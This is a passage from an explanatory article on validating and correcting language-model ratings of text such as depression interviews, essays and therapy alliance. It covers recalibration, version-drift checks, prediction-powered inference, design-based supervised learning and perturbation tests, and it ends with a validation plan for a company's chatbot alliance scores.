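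One rule sets the threshold so that the rater flags the same number of the 40 labelled people as screen positive by their own answers. This raised accuracy from 61 to 75 per cent and cut disagreement between raters from 40 to 20 per cent. The results in the 86 newer interviews were almost the same. Using 80 labelled people instead of 40 made no difference, and using 20 worked nearly as well.

An accuracy of 75 per cent is still modest, since a rule that flagged nobody would be right for the 70 per cent of participants who scored below 10 on the PHQ-8. Other rules involve a trade-off between reducing disagreement and finding positive cases. Converting scores with a linear regression cut disagreement to 16 per cent, but the median rater then found only 42 per cent of the people who screened positive. A threshold low enough to keep at least 80 per cent of the labelled positive cases found 78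 per cent of the remaining positive cases, but disagreement was 27 per cent.

New thresholds don't change how each rater ranks people, so some disagreement remains. Lin also tried setting aside people on whom fewer than 80 per cent of the recalibrated raters agreed. The majority classified 86 per cent of the remaining people correctly. But this set aside 21 of the 45 people who screened positive and only 22 of the 104 who didn't, so most of the improvement came from leaving out difficult cases. Setting people aside helps patients only if a clinician then sees them.

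Corrections don't always work in a new setting. When Lin applied the offsets from the first interviews to the newer ones, the median share of people flagged fell from 51 to 23 per cent, below the 34 per cent who screened positive. Thresholds that matched the number of positive cases transferred better, flagging 37 per cent. A clinic would need some questionnaires from its own patients to know which result to expect.

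Sunkavalli tested a similar correction in his essay audit, using "anchor" essays that people had already marked. Subtracting a model's average error on 100 anchor essays from its scores on other essays reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points out of 1,000, and using ten anchor essays reduced it to 167. With a pass mark of 600, the share of all essays that Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed fell from 56 to 10 per cent, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1 to 16 per cent. It still wrongly passed or failed about a quarter of the essays.

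An offset can also vary along the scale. On two of the four sets of English essays, all 11 models were more lenient towards weak essays than towards strong ones, relative to human markers. On another set, the typical pattern was the reverse. Subtracting the same number from every score can't correct this. If alliance scores followed the pattern of the first two sets, a model would score the worst sessions too high, and those are the sessions a supervisor most needs to find.

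### Detecting a change of model

Anchor texts can also reveal when a new model version scores differently. Sunkavalli compared two versions' marks for the same essays and tested whether the average difference was zero. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five version changes he studied at least 86 per cent of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

On average, correcting each version separately with 100 anchor essays removed the false 133-point decline between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. For any one school, the correction could still be wrong by about 13 points in either direction. A school also has to save the old version's marks in advance, because the supplier may withdraw that version, as happened to Sonnet 4 during the audit.

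This check could miss construct drift, because the average alliance score might stay the same even if a new version gave more weight to politeness and less to agreement about goals. Lin therefore recommends keeping the whole configuration fixed, including the wording, the transcription method and the software that runs the model, and validating again after any change.

### Estimating how common depression is

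Researchers can estimate what share of an app's users are depressed without scoring every user correctly. Prediction-powered inference combines a model's scores for many people with questionnaire answers from a random few. It takes the model's average score and adds the average of questionnaire score minus model score among the people who answered the questionnaire.

Suppose a model flags 50 per cent of 10,000 users, and 200 randomly chosen users also answer the PHQ-8. The model flags 48 per cent of those 200, but only 32 per cent screen positive by their own answers. The estimate for all users is

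50 + (32 − 48) = 34 per cent.

The estimate is higher than 32 because the sample happened to contain slightly fewer flagged people than the whole group, and so perhaps slightly fewer depressed people too. How much to adjust for this depends on how informative the flags are. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula with a weight λ:

estimate = λ × (model's average for unlabelled people) + average of (questionnaire − λ × model) for labelled people.

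If the 50 per cent is treated as the figure for unlabelled users, λ = 1 gives the 34 per cent above, while λ = 0 leaves out the model and gives 32 per cent. Any value of λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, even if the model is biased, but a bad choice makes the estimate less precise.

For example, suppose the model correctly flags 22 per cent of the 200 people, wrongly flags 26 per cent and misses 10 per cent. The questionnaires alone give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±6.5 percentage points. Adding 9,800 model scores with λ = 1 widens the interval to ±8. The best weight here is about 0.27, which narrows the interval only to ±6.2.

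*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of labels a study needs by about R², the share of variance they explain. In this example, the flags and the questionnaire correlate at .28, so the study would need about 8 per cent fewer questionnaires. With a correlation of .67, which Tieleman and colleagues achieved with their trained model, it would need about 45 per cent fewer.

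In Lin's data, the ratings added little precision. With 40 labelled participants, the confidence intervals were 25 to 27 percentage points wide with or without the ratings. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a similarly small gain when models' preferences between answers correlated only weakly with people's.

The method also depends on random sampling. If depressed users are less likely to return the questionnaire, the difference found among those who return it doesn't apply to everyone. Even an accurate estimate of 34 per cent doesn't identify which users are depressed.

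### Correcting relations between variables

In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90 per cent accurate. The regression's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time.

Pita cites a case in which four language models coded 2,407 real interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the 19 codes, the errors were related to interviewees' characteristics. For one of these codes, low educational ambition, errors differed so much between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and of daughters, that they could reverse the direction of a relationship.

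Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, corrects such a regression using a random sample of expert labels. The researcher first trains a statistical model to predict the expert's label from the language model's label and other known variables. Cases without an expert label keep this prediction. Each case with one gets

corrected value = prediction + (expert label − prediction) / probability of selection.

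Suppose experts rate a random tenth of therapy sessions. For one of these sessions, the predicted alliance is 4 and the expert's rating is 3, so the corrected value is 4 + (3 − 4) / 0.1 = −6. This value is not meaningful as a score for the session. The error counts ten times because the session also represents nine others that no expert rated. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected values. Egami and colleagues prove that this removes the bias in large samples, however biased the language model is, provided every case had a known chance of being selected for expert rating. In 18 datasets, the method had low bias, accurate confidence intervals, and overall error competitive with other methods.

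The method is designed for a model-coded outcome and explanatory variables whose values are already known, such as a speaker's age. If a model scores both alliance and satisfaction, correcting only satisfaction gives the relation between clients' real satisfaction and the model's score for alliance. In the earlier example of shared-annotator bias, a true correlation of 0.20 appeared as 0.35. Correcting only satisfaction would give 0.14, because it removes the effect of the shared impression but not the weakening caused by imperfect alliance scores.

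Correcting both variables requires both questionnaires from the same clients. The correlation between two standardised scores is the average of their product. Suppose this average is 0.25 for the model's scores across 10,000 sessions. In 500 randomly chosen sessions, it is 0.27 for the model's scores and 0.03 for the clients' own answers. The corrected correlation is 0.25 + (0.03 − 0.27) = 0.01. Nobody could have calculated the 0.03 if half of these clients had answered only the alliance questionnaire and the other half only the satisfaction questionnaire.

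The correction removes the bias, but it may not improve precision. If the scores are normally distributed and the model is as accurate as in the earlier example, the confidence interval is about ±0.09, the same as from the 500 pairs of questionnaires alone. Choosing the best weight for the model's scores would narrow it to about ±0.08. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probability for every possible answer, instead of only its top answer, can also improve precision.

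All of this assumes that the reference labels are correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, relax that assumption for human coders. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert labels a random subset of it. The method uses the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In experiments where the coders' labels contained useful information, this reduced error by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using the expert's labels alone. But the method still treats the expert's judgement as correct, so if the expert mistakes a client's politeness for a good alliance, the corrected results will contain the same mistake.

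### Separate calls and different models

Researchers can reduce halo without human labels by asking for each score in a separate call. Sunkavalli had six cheaper models mark 125 Brazilian essays this way. The median leftover correlation between skills, his measure of halo, fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. If halo in alliance and satisfaction scores fell by the same proportion, a false correlation of 0.25 between two unrelated constructs would fall to about 0.13. Some halo remains, presumably because the same model still reads the same text each time.

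Using a different model for each variable helps only if the models make different errors. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study a related problem, in which several judges check a label that may be wrong. Suppose half of all alliance scores are wrong, and each checking model approves every correct score and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, three approvals raise the probability that a score is right from 50 to 97 per cent. If polite wording misleads all the models in the same cases, the first approval raises it to 77 per cent and the other two add nothing.

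Yang and colleagues prove that a method that assumes errors are unrelated can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label. Their method tracks two possible explanations for agreement, that the label is right and that the judges share a bias, and it can request a fresh label or a final ruling instead of another check. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it reduced the combined penalty for checks and mistakes by an average of 4.65 per cent compared with a simpler version. The gain is modest, but the reasoning applies directly to panels of similar models.

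When a study correlates alliance with satisfaction and uses a different model to score each, the two models' errors may still be related. Researchers can check this in a sample of clients who answered both questionnaires, by subtracting each client's answers from the models' scores and correlating the differences. If these differences correlate as strongly as when one model scored both variables, using a second model has not helped.

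### The right code for the right reasons

None of these corrections can show that a score measures alliance and not, say, politeness. Pita's procedure, which he calls grain calibration, is meant to do this by breaking a construct into components, with a supporting passage for each. For "care" in moral foundations theory, the components become three yes-or-no questions: whether the text mentions suffering or vulnerability, whether the welfare of a sentient being is at stake, and whether the writer takes an evaluative stance towards the suffering. A clinical report of an injury could pass the first two but should fail the third.

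A simple regression then uses the answers to predict human coders' decisions, and its weights show how much each answer contributes. If nearly all the weight falls on the mention of suffering, the instrument is detecting a topic, even if it agrees well with the coders. The researcher rewrites the questions and repeats the process until the weights fit the theory. Two other signs of a problem are a large gap between the combined answers and a single direct prompt, and answers that always change together although the theory treats them as separate.

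Pita has not yet published a test of the full procedure. As partial support, he cites the speed-dating study, in which a model's predictions explained roughly twice as much of the variance in outcomes when the task was broken into parts. This is evidence that dividing a task can improve predictions, but not that the weights show how a model reached its code.

A researcher can keep revising the questions until the weights match the theory, so the final version needs testing on new texts. The model may also answer the smaller questions using shortcuts. For example, it could record that a client accepted the therapist's plan because she wrote "that sounds good", and quote those words as evidence. A reader could at least see the quotation and object, which isn't possible with a bare score of 5.

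### Scores that change only when they should

Another way to test meaning is to alter a text and see whether the score changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid rater's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the construct unchanged, and should change when an edit alters the construct. A model that always gives the same answer meets the first requirement perfectly but fails the second.

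Chen and colleagues' construct was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One family of models edited claims, and another checked the edits. Some edits widened a claim, for example to a larger population. Others made it more confident, for example by removing "may", or changed only the style or layout. Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited then judged whether the claim had become stronger. Chen and colleagues kept only the edits whose intended effect a majority confirmed.

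Seven models from other families graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues chose each model's cut-off so that at least 90 per cent of harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. These are some of the average results:

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | Yes | 45% |
| Condition removed | Yes | 38% |
| Wider population | Yes | 30% |
| Intensifier added | Yes | 24% |
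| Hedge removed | Yes | 21% |
| Clauses reordered | No | 8% |
| Tone or register changed | No | 5% |
| Layout changed | No | 3% |

Overall, the verdict changed for 31.9 per cent of meaningful edits and 5.5 per cent of harmless ones, so the models were responding to the construct to some extent. But a robustness test that used only harmless edits would have made them look excellent. Even the best of the seven, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44 per cent of the meaningful changes. None of the seven was among the strongest models of 2026, and a coarse grading scale may have hidden some of their sensitivity.

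Chen and colleagues dropped two kinds of padding edits that they had meant to be harmless, because annotators disagreed about whether the edits changed the claim. Some early padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which do add a claim.

An alliance study could use the same design. Changing "you seemed to get it" to "you seemed to be reading from a script" should lower the score, while correcting the client's spelling should not. This would test whether the model responds to the alliance a client expresses, but not whether its scores match what she feels.

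### A validation plan for alliance with a chatbot

A company might want to use a language model's scores to report how strong an alliance users form with its support chatbot. If it claims that the scores reflect how users experience the alliance, the criterion has to be users' own ratings, not those of trained readers.

The company first tests prompts on 100 pilot conversations, which it then excludes from the study. It fixes the model version, prompt, answer format, transcript preparation and scoring rule, and publishes these with its planned analysis. It also saves the scores for 100 anchor conversations. If the supplier changes the model, the company can rescore these conversations to measure the shift in the average score, but it will need new questionnaires to check that the scores still mean the same thing.

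Next the company invites randomly chosen users to answer two questionnaires straight after a conversation. One is the short client form of the Working Alliance Inventory, reworded for a chatbot, and the other asks how satisfied they were with the conversation. Satisfaction is the rival construct, because a user can be satisfied with a quick answer without feeling any bond or agreeing on any goal. Suppose 600 users respond, with one conversation each. The company compares respondents' model scores with those of users who didn't respond, to check for obvious differences between the two groups.

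The company then runs two shuffle tests. In the first, it randomly reassigns the alliance questionnaires among all 600 users, as Lin did with depression questionnaires. Their correlation with the model's scores should fall to about zero. Satisfaction could still explain the original correlation, so in the second test the company reassigns the questionnaires only among users who reported the same level of satisfaction. If the model's alliance scores contain information beyond satisfaction, they should correlate clearly more strongly with the real questionnaires than with these shuffled ones.

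Before seeing any results, the company commits to two conditions. The model's alliance scores must correlate at least .36 with users' alliance ratings, the average correlation between therapists' and clients' ratings. The correlation must also be above the range that contains 95 per cent of the results in the second shuffle test. With 600 users, a partial correlation of .13, holding satisfaction constant, would meet the second condition about 90 per cent of the time.

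Here is a result that would count as failure:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's alliance score and users' alliance ratings | .39 |
| Model's alliance score and users' satisfaction | .45 |
| Users' alliance ratings and their satisfaction | .80 |
| Alliance ratings shuffled among all users | −.08 to .08 |
| Alliance ratings shuffled within levels of satisfaction | .32 to .40 |

The correlation of .39 meets the first condition, and the ordinary shuffle test seems to support the scores' validity. But the model's scores would have matched the alliance rating of another, equally satisfied person about as well. They also correlate more strongly with satisfaction than with alliance.

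This wouldn't prove that transcripts contain no information about alliance. When users' own ratings of two things correlate at .80, the two are hard to tell apart with any measure, and a larger study might find a small difference. The company still could not call the scores a measure of alliance, but it could test them as a measure of satisfaction and call them that if they passed.
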